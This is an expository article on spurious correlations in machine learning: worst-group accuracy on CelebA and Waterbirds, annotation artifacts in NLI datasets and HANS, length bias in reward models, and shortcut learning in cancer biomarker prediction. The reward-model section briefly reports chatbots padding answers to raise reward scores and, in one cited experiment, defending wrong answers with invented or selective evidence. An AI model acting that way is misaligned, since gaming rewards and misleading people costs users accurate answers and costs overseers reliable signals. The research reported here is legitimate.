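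Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though the groups don't have to be exact. One CelebA experiment replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four distracting attributes: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Combined with hair colour, these five attributes give 64 groups. Group DRO trained with these groups was 78.9% accurate on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it was trained with the true gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

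### Larger models and worse results for blond men

Regularization limits what a model can fit, and so does making the model smaller. Sagawa and colleagues varied model size in their 2020 paper on overparameterization. They trained every model in the main experiment with reweighting and reported error rates.

The CelebA experiments used a ResNet-10, a shallower version of ResNet-50, and increased its width (the number of features in each layer) from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group and 25.6% of the test examples. As the networks grew wider, worst-group training error fell to zero, while worst-group test error rose above 60%. Average test error fell over the same range of widths.

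For Waterbirds, they used a fixed, ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 to turn each image into a list of features. They then computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of these features, set negative values to zero, and fitted a linear classifier to the results. The number of random combinations is the size of the model. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 combinations and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Among the models that fitted all the training images, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

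Ordinary training gave poor results at every size. The worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds, while the lowest average errors, 4.6% and 4.2%, came from very large models. Model size therefore matters for the worst group mainly when training tries to protect that group. The small models benefited a great deal from reweighting, and the large ones got little or nothing from it. (The first synthetic model, in a later section, shows why fixed weights lose their effect once a model fits all the data.)

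A large model with a strong penalty on its weights can't fit every training example either, so size isn't the whole explanation. When Sagawa and colleagues added such a penalty, the large reweighted models did much better on their worst groups. On Waterbirds, larger models then seemed to do better than smaller ones, but on CelebA a small network still had the lowest worst-group error, at least with the one penalty strength tried there. These mixed results don't support a general rule that small models are safer. The experiments show that a model with zero training error may have memorized the minority examples, and that reweighting doesn't prevent this.

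### Discarding most of the photographs

The same paper reports that subsampling reverses the trend. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 photographs, so a balanced set of four groups has 5,548, or 3.4% of the training data. The balanced Waterbirds set has 224 images.

When the researchers trained on these balanced sets without weighting the examples, larger models had *lower* worst-group and average errors. The table compares the CelebA results.

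| Network and training | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Widest, ordinary training on all data | 4.6% | Above 50% |
| Narrowest, reweighting on all data | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Wide, reweighting on all data | Below 11.3% | Above 60% |
| Wide, subsampling to 3.4% of the data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The wide subsampled network did much better on the worst group than the small reweighted one, and slightly better on average. But it was less accurate on average than the widest network trained in the ordinary way. On 10,000 new photographs with CelebA's proportions, about 85 of them showing blond men, the ordinary network would make about 460 mistakes, at least 43 of them on blond men. The subsampled network would make about 1,110, at most 13 of them on blond men.

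The extra mistakes make sense because subsampling keeps fewer than 2% of the women who are not blond, so the network trains on far less of the variety in brown, red, black and grey hair. Subsampling also makes blond and non-blond people equally common in the training data, although only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond. Like reweighting and group DRO, it needs group labels for the training data.

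In their slides on the 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues describe a possible tension between using all the data and using large models. Both lower the average error, but combining them gave poor results for the worst group. Their tuned group DRO network of 2019, however, was a large ResNet-50 that used all the CelebA data, and its errors of 7.1% on average and 11.1% on the worst group were both lower than those for subsampling. The comparison isn't a fair test, since that network was deeper, had already trained on other images and used strong regularization. But it suggests that the tension applies to large models that fit all their training data, and perhaps not to large models in general.

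Later work by Kirichenko and colleagues supports part of the subsampling result. Their last-layer retraining, which did well on Waterbirds, also relies on a small group-balanced set, but only for the last layer, so it wastes much less data. Its success is good evidence that balanced data helps, but not that discarding 97% of the data is the best way to train a whole network.

A balanced set can also be too small to help. The smallest CelebA group had more than a thousand photographs, but many real datasets have far fewer examples of their rarest group.

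### A 2026 comparison with eight examples per minority group

Delzer and Bender tested this kind of scarcity in their April 2026 reproducibility study. They trained networks on nine tasks drawn from five datasets, four of which came in two versions. For the hair-colour task they used only 1,000 CelebA photographs, 800 for training and 200 for validation. Each minority group had eight photographs in the training set and two in the validation set.

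In the *symmetric* version of the task, 98% of the people in each hair-colour class are of that class's usual gender. In the *asymmetric* version, 98% of the blond people are women, while the non-blond people are half women and half men. The asymmetric version is closer to CelebA's natural proportions.

The networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights. In seven of the nine tasks, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy was 100% in training but between 1.0% and 42.1% in testing. The two hair-colour tasks had some of the better test results, at 38.2% and 40.6%. Delzer and Bender suggest that gender is a relatively complex feature and therefore harder to exploit than a watermark or a background colour. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in how hard the core feature is to learn.

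The asymmetric result is close to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got with 1,387 blond men in the training data, but the networks and training procedures were too different for the match to mean much. As in 2019, a network can be perfect on a minority group in training and still be wrong about most of its new members.

The researchers then applied five corrective methods to the same trained networks. The first two were last-layer retraining (deep feature reweighting) and group DRO. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's decisions:

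- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious attribute, and removes that component from every example.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction but leaves the features in place. It trains the network further with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** uses an image generator to change each photograph just enough to flip the network's answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct label has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered photograph goes into the training data with its original label.

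For hair colour, CFKD might make a blond woman's face look more masculine until the network's prediction changes to "not blond". The teacher would see that the hair is still blond, and the network would then have something close to a new training photograph of a blond man.

The table gives the results for hair colour, with true group labels supplied to the methods that need them. "Group average" is the unweighted average of the four group accuracies, so blond men count as much as any other group.

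| Method | Symmetric, group average | Symmetric, worst group | Asymmetric, group average | Asymmetric, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.7% | 38.2% | 76.2% | 40.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 73.1% | 35.8% | 76.9% | 41.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.0% | 39.4% | 77.2% | 43.0% |
| P-ClArC | 74.4% | 38.8% | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| RR-ClArC | 74.5% | 55.8% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CFKD | 79.1% | 52.1% | 87.2% | 67.9% |

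Last-layer retraining and group DRO barely changed the results. The smallest test group has 165 photographs, so the apparent drop from 38.2% to 35.8% is a difference of only four photographs. RR-ClArC and CFKD clearly improved the results, but even with CFKD, the model misclassified about a third of the worst group in the better case.

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tasks. But in the asymmetric version of a cancer-detection task, which used tissue images from two hospitals, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

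The setup put the older methods at a disadvantage. Group DRO is normally used from the start of training, but here it was used to correct a network that had already learned the correlation. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training photographs, which probably made it less effective. It had 32 of them for hair colour, eight from each group. On a set of ovarian follicle images, where it had 372, it raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method on that task. This fits the idea that a balanced set has to reach a certain size to be useful, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

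CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher, a stand-in for a human expert, was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a balanced version of the data. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so an independent comparison would be valuable. But CFKD doesn't need group labels, which proved hard to get. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. The resulting labels weren't good enough to use in either version of the hair-colour task, probably because the signs of gender are spread over the whole face.

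## Text data: negation words in inference datasets and length in preference data

In natural language inference, a model reads a *premise*, which it should take as true, and a *hypothesis*, then decides how they are related. The right label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it can't be true, and *neutral* if it could be either true or false. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open whether the dogs are chasing a stick.

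The core feature is the relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the label, but in the two largest datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, it often is. SNLI has about 550,000 pairs, with photo captions as premises. MultiNLI has about 425,000 pairs, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

### How negation words got into the contradictions

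For both datasets, paid online crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers' habits left patterns in the text, which they call *annotation artifacts*. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. For example, one contradiction of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks was that she was not taking money for them. Neutral hypotheses often add a reason or purpose, such as that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family. Entailed hypotheses often drop detail, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal".

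The instructions given to SNLI's workers may have encouraged some of these habits. The example of the two dogs in the field comes from those instructions, and its sample answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause about catching a stick. All three patterns appear in the data.

To find the most telling words, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

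$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\, p(\text{label})}$$

Pointwise mutual information is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as chance would predict, and $\log 3$ when they do so three times as often. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. But each of the five words most typical of contradictions in MultiNLI appeared in at most 7.6% of those contradictions. As with blond hair in CelebA, the correlation is lopsided, because a negation word is good evidence for "contradiction" but its absence is only weak evidence against it.

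Hypothesis length was also a cue to the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

### Hiding the premise

Gururangan and colleagues tested how well these patterns predict the label by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone, with counts of words and adjacent word pairs as its only input. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same kind of test with a neural network. The table compares both classifiers with always giving the most common label, which is the appropriate chance level here.

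| Dataset | Most common label | Word-count classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Some of those answers are correct by chance. If the word-count classifier could determine the label from the hypothesis for a share $s$ of the examples and guessed at random among three labels for the rest, its accuracy would be $s + (1-s)/3$. By this rough estimate, the hypothesis alone reveals the label in about half of SNLI examples and three-tenths of MultiNLI examples.

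Poliak and colleagues tested a network on the hypotheses from ten datasets, without the premises. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on datasets with hypotheses written by crowd workers, but artifacts also appeared in a dataset whose hypotheses software had generated from templates. The network reached 86.6% there, while the best published result was 80.6%.

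A model that *can* see the premise might still use it. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. They then tested three full models on both parts. The best of the three scored 87.6% on MultiNLI's easy examples and 64.1% on its hard ones. It must have used the premise to some extent, since 64.1% is far above chance, but its overall score of 77.0% owed a lot to the easy examples. (Hard examples may also be harder for reasons that have nothing to do with artifacts.)

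Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the artifacts across the labels rather than deleting the easy examples from the training data. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a new artifact that signals that the hypothesis is not a contradiction. Some easy examples are also worth learning from, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal.

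The gap between what a dataset offers and what a model uses is the subject of more recent work by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*. In MultiNLI, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for examples with the word "never" as for those without it. That number describes the data and could be true whether or not a given model pays attention to the word. Their method tests the model itself:

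1. A language model proposes surface patterns, each written as a small computer program that checks whether an example has the pattern.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a label, both in one part of the data and in a second part held back for checking.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing how the two sentences relate, and another language model checks the edit.
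4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly after the edit, the method counts the pattern as one that the classifier relies on.

BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers commonly train further on MultiNLI, relied on nine of the ten patterns tested. RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six. It did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used, even though both trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, the method found patterns in the data, but the classifier relied on none of them.

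### Six groups in MultiNLI

The third dataset in Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper is MultiNLI, with the presence of a negation word as the spurious attribute. Three labels and two values of the attribute make six groups. The training set has 206,175 examples, and the smallest group, entailment with negation, has 1,521, or 0.7%. MultiNLI's official test labels are not public, so they pooled the labeled data and made their own split, with 30% for testing.

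They count an example as negated only if its hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". "Not" isn't on the list, so the contradiction about the woman and her bamboo sticks would count as having no negation. The groups therefore capture only part of the cue.

The table gives results for BERT with ordinary training and with group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group is doing worst.

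| Training length | Method | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fits the data | Ordinary | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Until it fits the data | Group DRO | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Stopped early | Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Stopped early | Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is about 17 points, much smaller than for Waterbirds and CelebA. Group DRO again helped only when training stopped before the model had fitted nearly all the training data. A stronger penalty on large weights, which had worked for the image datasets, did not help BERT.

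*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral examples with negation, although entailment with negation is the smallest group. This may be because entailed hypotheses often repeat words from the premise. The repetition could make a model more likely to predict "entailment" despite a negation word that favors "contradiction", and neutral examples have less repetition.

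### HANS and the word-overlap rule

Words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise are also a cue. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models follow the *lexical overlap heuristic*, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors", which uses the same words to describe a different event.

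The rule has two narrower versions. In the *subsequence* version, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the *constituent* version, that stretch is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 pairs that support the general rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation.

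These pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, so BERT could hardly have learned the rule from them alone. It probably generalized from a looser pattern, in which entailed hypotheses tend to share words with their premises.

The researchers built a test called HANS, in which the rule applies to every example and is right for exactly half of them. For each of the rule's three versions, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. Each template produced 1,000 examples, for 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that any noun could plausibly go with any verb, which kept a model from answering by spotting absurd sentences. HANS counts neutral and contradiction together as "non-entailment" because the difference between them was often unclear.

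A BERT model trained on MultiNLI, where its test accuracy was 84%, gave these results:

| Version of the rule | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy where it holds | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 98% | 16% |

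These numbers average about 55% over the whole test, close to what random guessing would score, because BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. Its accuracy was 0% when the subject and object were swapped, as with the doctors and the lawyer.

HANS's sentences are simple but sometimes strange, so McCoy and colleagues also tested people. Three linguists averaged 97% accuracy, and 95 online workers averaged 76%. The workers were about equally accurate where the rule held (75%) and where it failed (77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from relying on overlap.

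The 0% score is surprising because separate experiments had shown that BERT can keep track of subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MultiNLI did little to make the model use this ability. Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining suggests something similar for Waterbirds, where networks had learned useful features of the birds but gave them too little weight.

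The researchers then added 30,000 new HANS-style examples to the training data, about 8% of its original size. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in every category of HANS, while its MultiNLI score barely changed. Because BERT could have memorized the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. Accuracy rose from 1% to 93% on sentences such as "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", even though BERT had not seen that template, but stayed at 0% on passive sentences. On a word-order test created by other researchers, accuracy on cases where the rule gives the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The added data made BERT rely less on the rule, but BERT still applied it to some unfamiliar constructions.

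Ravuru and Srivastava got a smaller gain without writing any examples. They used the patterns from their automatic search to form balanced groups and retrained only the last layer on those groups. Accuracy on HANS rose by up to 12.58 points.

### Recent language models

Researchers still use these tests. Gourabathina and colleagues include MultiNLI among their benchmarks for 2026, and *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses accuracy on HANS's non-entailment examples as its key measure of reliance on shallow rules. But BERT's scores are out of date. Large language models can now answer inference questions from a written instruction, without training on MultiNLI's labels, so they have less opportunity to learn its artifacts.

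Language models still seem to benefit from shortcuts in inference datasets. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from inference examples, which should leave too little to reason about, and measured how much above-chance performance survived. For example, if chance is 33%, a model that fell from 90% to 70% would keep $(70-33)/(90-33)$, or about 65%, of its above-chance performance. Models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% on MultiNLI. On ANLI, a harder dataset whose writers tried to fool a model, they kept only 14% to 29%.

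Another possible explanation is that the models saw MultiNLI during training and remembered the answers. To test this, the researchers wrote 368 new examples. All eight large language models kept more of their performance on examples in MultiNLI's style than on examples without its cues. That advantage disappeared when the researchers removed function words, which include "no" and "not". Memory can't explain a result on new examples, so the study makes a good case that the models use shortcuts. However, the new set is small, and it is still unknown whether models that reason before answering behave the same way.

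Word overlap also still affects model performance. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) compared inference examples containing metaphors with paraphrased versions. The models mostly did better on the originals, in which the premise and hypothesis shared more words. But examples with low overlap also tended to have longer sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

The artifacts also remain when a language model writes the hypotheses. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's test examples and 88% on examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses therefore seem to contain many of the same artifacts as the crowd workers', and to contain them more consistently.

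Careful dataset construction may reduce these artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of the language model Gemma-3-27B fell from about 87 to about 24 when the model saw only the hypothesis. That is encouraging, but a model can learn habits peculiar to a dataset only by training on its hypotheses, as Gururangan and colleagues' classifier did, so a low score from a model without such training would be weaker evidence that the dataset has no artifacts.

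Some methods correct the full model by giving less weight in training to examples that a hypothesis-only model answers confidently. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the words a hypothesis-only model associated with contradiction were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Removing the correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points. SNLI's test set has the same artifacts as its training set, so this result doesn't measure how much the correction would help on other data.

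### Reward models and longer answers

A different kind of text data has a spurious feature that is harder to classify as spurious. Developers of chatbots collect *preference data*, in which people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to give any answer $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. In the usual setup, named after Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer the first answer:

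$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In preference data, the label is the preferred answer, and the core feature is whatever makes an answer good, such as being correct and clear. The candidate spurious attribute is which answer is longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets. So pairs in which people chose the longer answer are the majority group, and pairs in which they chose the shorter one are the minority.

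A reward model that relies on length can do more damage than a classifier that relies on grass. The classifier only receives photographs, but a chatbot trained with the reward model writes the answers being scored, and will learn to add words if they raise the score. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a standard method that compares several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The average answer on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words).

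### Measuring reliance on length

Researchers often measure a reward model's reliance on length by correlating its scores with answer length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 for reward models it describes as trained to have no length bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.468 for its corrected reward model, the lowest of the methods it compared.

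It is hard to say how much of a correlation like that is a fault. Suppose that answers have a true quality $q$ and a length $\ell$, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the correlation between them is $c$. Suppose also that the reward model's score is $q + b\ell$, where $b$ is its reliance on length as such. Then

$$\text{corr}(\text{score}, \ell) = \frac{c + b}{\sqrt{1 + 2bc + b^2}}$$

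A score of 0.47 could come from $c = 0$ and $b = 0.53$, a strong bias where length is unrelated to quality, or equally from $c = 0.47$ and $b = 0$, a perfect measurement of quality. The correlation should therefore equal $c$, which is unknown and may not be zero. Comparing two reward models on the same answers is safer, because $c$ is then the same for both.

An experiment can get closer to $b$ by changing an answer's length but not its content, much as Ravuru and Srivastava removed a cue from a sentence without changing its label. A researcher could, for example, pad an answer with repetition and see whether its score rises. Accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer is also informative, because those pairs are the minority group. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first two stages of their method to a preference dataset, RewardBench2, and found interpretable spurious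 correlations. Those stages examine only the data, so they can't show that a reward model uses the correlations.

### What corrections change

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three standard corrections for length bias. Developers can divide the reward by the answer's length, train the reward model to ignore length, or estimate the effect of length afterwards by regression and remove it. Division is the crudest method. According to the guide, raw rewards have no natural zero, and the effect of dividing depends on where zero lies. After division, a 200-token answer with a reward of 8 beats a 400-token answer with a reward of 10, at 0.04 per token against 0.025. Subtracting 20 from both rewards leaves the model's preferences unchanged, but dividing by length now favors the longer answer, at −0.025 against −0.06.

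*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines two other approaches. One is to sample the preference data so that it is balanced for length, much like balancing groups in an image dataset. The other is to split the reward into a part for quality and a part for length:

$$r(x, y) = r_q(x, y) + \rho \cdot \text{len}(y)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets the strength of the length term in the training loss. This term is meant to leave $r_q$ free to learn about quality.

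A successful correction should stop answers from growing without making them worse. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports this result for a method that rescales rewards to account for length. After training, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before, and its score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of chat quality, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models* found that chatbots trained with its corrected reward model did not get worse at tests of reasoning and knowledge. Most of the extra length in these experiments was therefore unnecessary.

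Correcting for one cue can leave others in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, each carrying some information about quality. If a correction stops rewarding length, training will push the chatbot toward the others. The paper cites an experiment in which RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing invented or selective evidence, which a length correction would not catch. People approved of the answers more often, though the answers were hardly more correct.

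Any correction also needs to be checked for its effect on length. *One Bias After Another* reports correlations before and after its correction in four cases. None fell, and one rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

### When a longer answer is better

Extra length can make an answer better, unlike a grassy background, which has no effect on whether an animal is a cow. A proof with every step is longer than one with a gap, and a reply that covers all parts of a question is usually longer than one that skips some. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an example from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Criteria for what an answer should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Criteria for what to leave out showed no such link with length. Some of the extra length was presumably material that belonged in the answer.

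Those who want length removed can reply that answers should be rewarded for their content rather than their word count. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment* takes this view and treats length as a superficial feature that distracts from quality. The argument is strongest when the reward model will be used to train a chatbot. Length may be a fair sign of effort in answers that people wrote without thinking about a score, but not once a chatbot can earn rewards by padding its answers.

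Some preference for length may be worth keeping, because the right length depends on the question. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in models that grade mathematical reasoning, describes a method called Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which separates a reward for length from a reward for quality, then recombines the two according to the question. Length can then count for more when the question asks for a detailed explanation than when it asks for a date.

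In the simple model above, if a reward model measures quality perfectly and a developer subtracts everything that length could predict, the corrected score's correlation with true quality is $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, where $c$ is the correlation between length and quality. This is about 0.95 when $c = 0.3$, so little is lost, but it falls to 0.8 when $c = 0.6$, which is a substantial loss. Removing the effect of length therefore makes more sense for questions where $c$ is small.

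The two camps may also have different labels in mind. Preference data records which answer people chose. If that choice is the label and people are swayed by length itself, then length helps determine the label, and a reward model that ignores it will predict people's choices less well. Developers usually care about which answer is actually better, and if that is the label, the same sensitivity to length is an error the model has learned from people.

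The results for Qwen3-8B fit either view. Average length hardly changed, but an average can stay the same while answers to hard questions get longer and answers to easy ones get shorter. Length rose early in training and then fell, which the researchers interpret as the model first using longer reasoning to improve its answers and later cutting the unnecessary parts.

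## Medical images: hospital, equipment and correlated findings as cues

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin, stained slices of tumour under a microscope. Some treatments also depend on the tumour's genes, which laboratories test separately. Because the slides already exist, researchers have trained networks to predict mutations and other molecular traits, called *biomarkers*, from digital images of them.

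In a 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick tested how far such predictions depend on correlated traits. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026). The networks often scored well overall, but much of their success came from features that merely accompany the biomarker.

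### Why a BRAF model may detect something else

BRAF is a gene involved in cell growth, and some drugs work on tumours with a particular mutation in it. Microsatellite instability (MSI) arises when a tumour's cells can no longer repair certain copying errors in their DNA, so that short repeated stretches change length. In colorectal cancer, the BRAF mutation and MSI often occur together.

MSI also tends to change how the tissue looks, for instance by drawing immune cells into the tumour. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which networks detected 90% of the tumours with MSI and correctly identified 86% of those without it. A network trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore do fairly well by detecting MSI. A March 2026 statement from the University of Warwick, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather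 than detecting true biology*, gives this as its main example.

Here the label is BRAF status and the spurious attribute is MSI. The spurious feature is the tissue patterns that occur with MSI, and the core feature is any changes the BRAF mutation itself causes in the tissue, which may be slight. Both features appear in the same tumour cells, much as hair is part of both features in CelebA.

That makes the shortcut hard to spot by eye. *Assessing Genotype-Phenotype Correlations with Deep Learning in Colorectal Cancer* describes a manual review of the image regions that most influenced a network's predictions in 25 cases. These regions were concentrated in tumour tissue and mostly excluded irrelevant marks such as pen on the glass, which would normally be reassuring. But patterns associated with MSI also drove the network's predictions for several other biomarkers.

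### Testing within subgroups

*Stratified testing* measures a model's performance separately among patients who share the same value of a suspected cue. An invented set of 1,000 patients shows how it works:

| | MSI | No MSI |
|---|---|---|
| **BRAF mutation** | 60 | 40 |
| **No BRAF mutation** | 90 | 810 |

Medical papers usually report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

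Now take a model that detects MSI perfectly and knows nothing else about BRAF. If one patient has the mutation and the other doesn't, the chance that only the first has MSI is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. In $0.4 \times 0.1 = 4\%$ of pairs only the second has MSI, and the model gets them the wrong way round. The remaining 42% are ties, so

$$\text{AUC} = 0.54 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.42 = 0.75$$

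However, all 150 patients with MSI get the same score, so the AUC among them is 0.5. It is also 0.5 among the other 850 patients. The model therefore does no better than chance within either group, even though it looked moderately good on the whole population.

Dawood and colleagues found drops like this in real models. The University of Warwick says that accuracy "fell substantially" when the models were tested only on patients with high-grade breast cancers or only on those with MSI-positive tumours, but it gives no figure. The Pathologist reports similar drops for models that predict MSI itself, within groups of patients defined by other linked molecular features. Performance also fell within groups of patients with similar tumour grades or similar total numbers of mutations. The drop from 0.75 to 0.5 in the invented example is an extreme case in which the model has no other information,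 not an estimate of the drop in the study.

The researchers also recommend permutation testing. In one version, a tester shuffles the BRAF labels among patients with MSI, and separately among patients without it. This keeps the link between BRAF and MSI but removes any other link between the label and the image. The model in the example would still have an AUC of 0.75 after the shuffle. A model that had learned something specific to BRAF would do worse on the shuffled labels than on the real ones.

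A model can perform worse within subgroups without having used a shortcut. Suppose a mutation makes tumours look more abnormal, and so raises their grade. Looking only at high-grade tumours then removes part of the mutation's effect, and a model that had correctly learned that effect would seem to get worse. This objection is stronger for grade, which summarises how the tissue looks, than for MSI. Small subgroups also make the results less precise, as with worst-group accuracy.

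Stratified testing also misses any cue that nobody recorded. In X-rays, such cues can include properties of the image signal itself, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026).

### Tumour grade as a baseline

Another check is to compare the networks with a simple model based on tumour *grade*, the rating pathologists already give for how abnormal a tumour's tissue looks. For certain prediction tasks, the University of Warwick reports accuracy scores of just over 80% for the networks and around 75% for grade alone, a difference of about five points. The university's statement doesn't define "accuracy scores", which could mean AUC rather than the share of correct answers.

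Two models can be about equally accurate for different reasons, so the similar scores don't prove that the networks rely on grade. The drops in performance within grade subgroups are better evidence. The extra five points may not come from the biomarker either, because the networks could have picked up MSI or some other correlated trait. Still, a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system should give more weight to the five points than to the 80%.

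Other researchers have found even smaller gains. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* compared networks with a "trivial model" that used only the patient's age and gender, the organ, and the side of the body the tumour was on. The trivial model performed about as well as the networks at predicting mutations in two genes, NRAS and PIK3CA.

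*Next-Generation Biomarkers* is much more positive, and describes the prediction of both MSI and BRAF as having reached "clinical-grade performance". This is compatible with the Warwick results, because a model can perform well across all patients while relying on a correlated trait. Whether that is good enough depends on which patients will be tested. A doctor who already knows that a tumour has MSI needs a BRAF prediction that works among tumours with MSI.

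Slides can also contain cues to where they came from. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists staining, scanner optics and image compression among the differences between laboratories. It describes one team that treated the research project and the glass slide as sources of bias and trained its network not to rely on them.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

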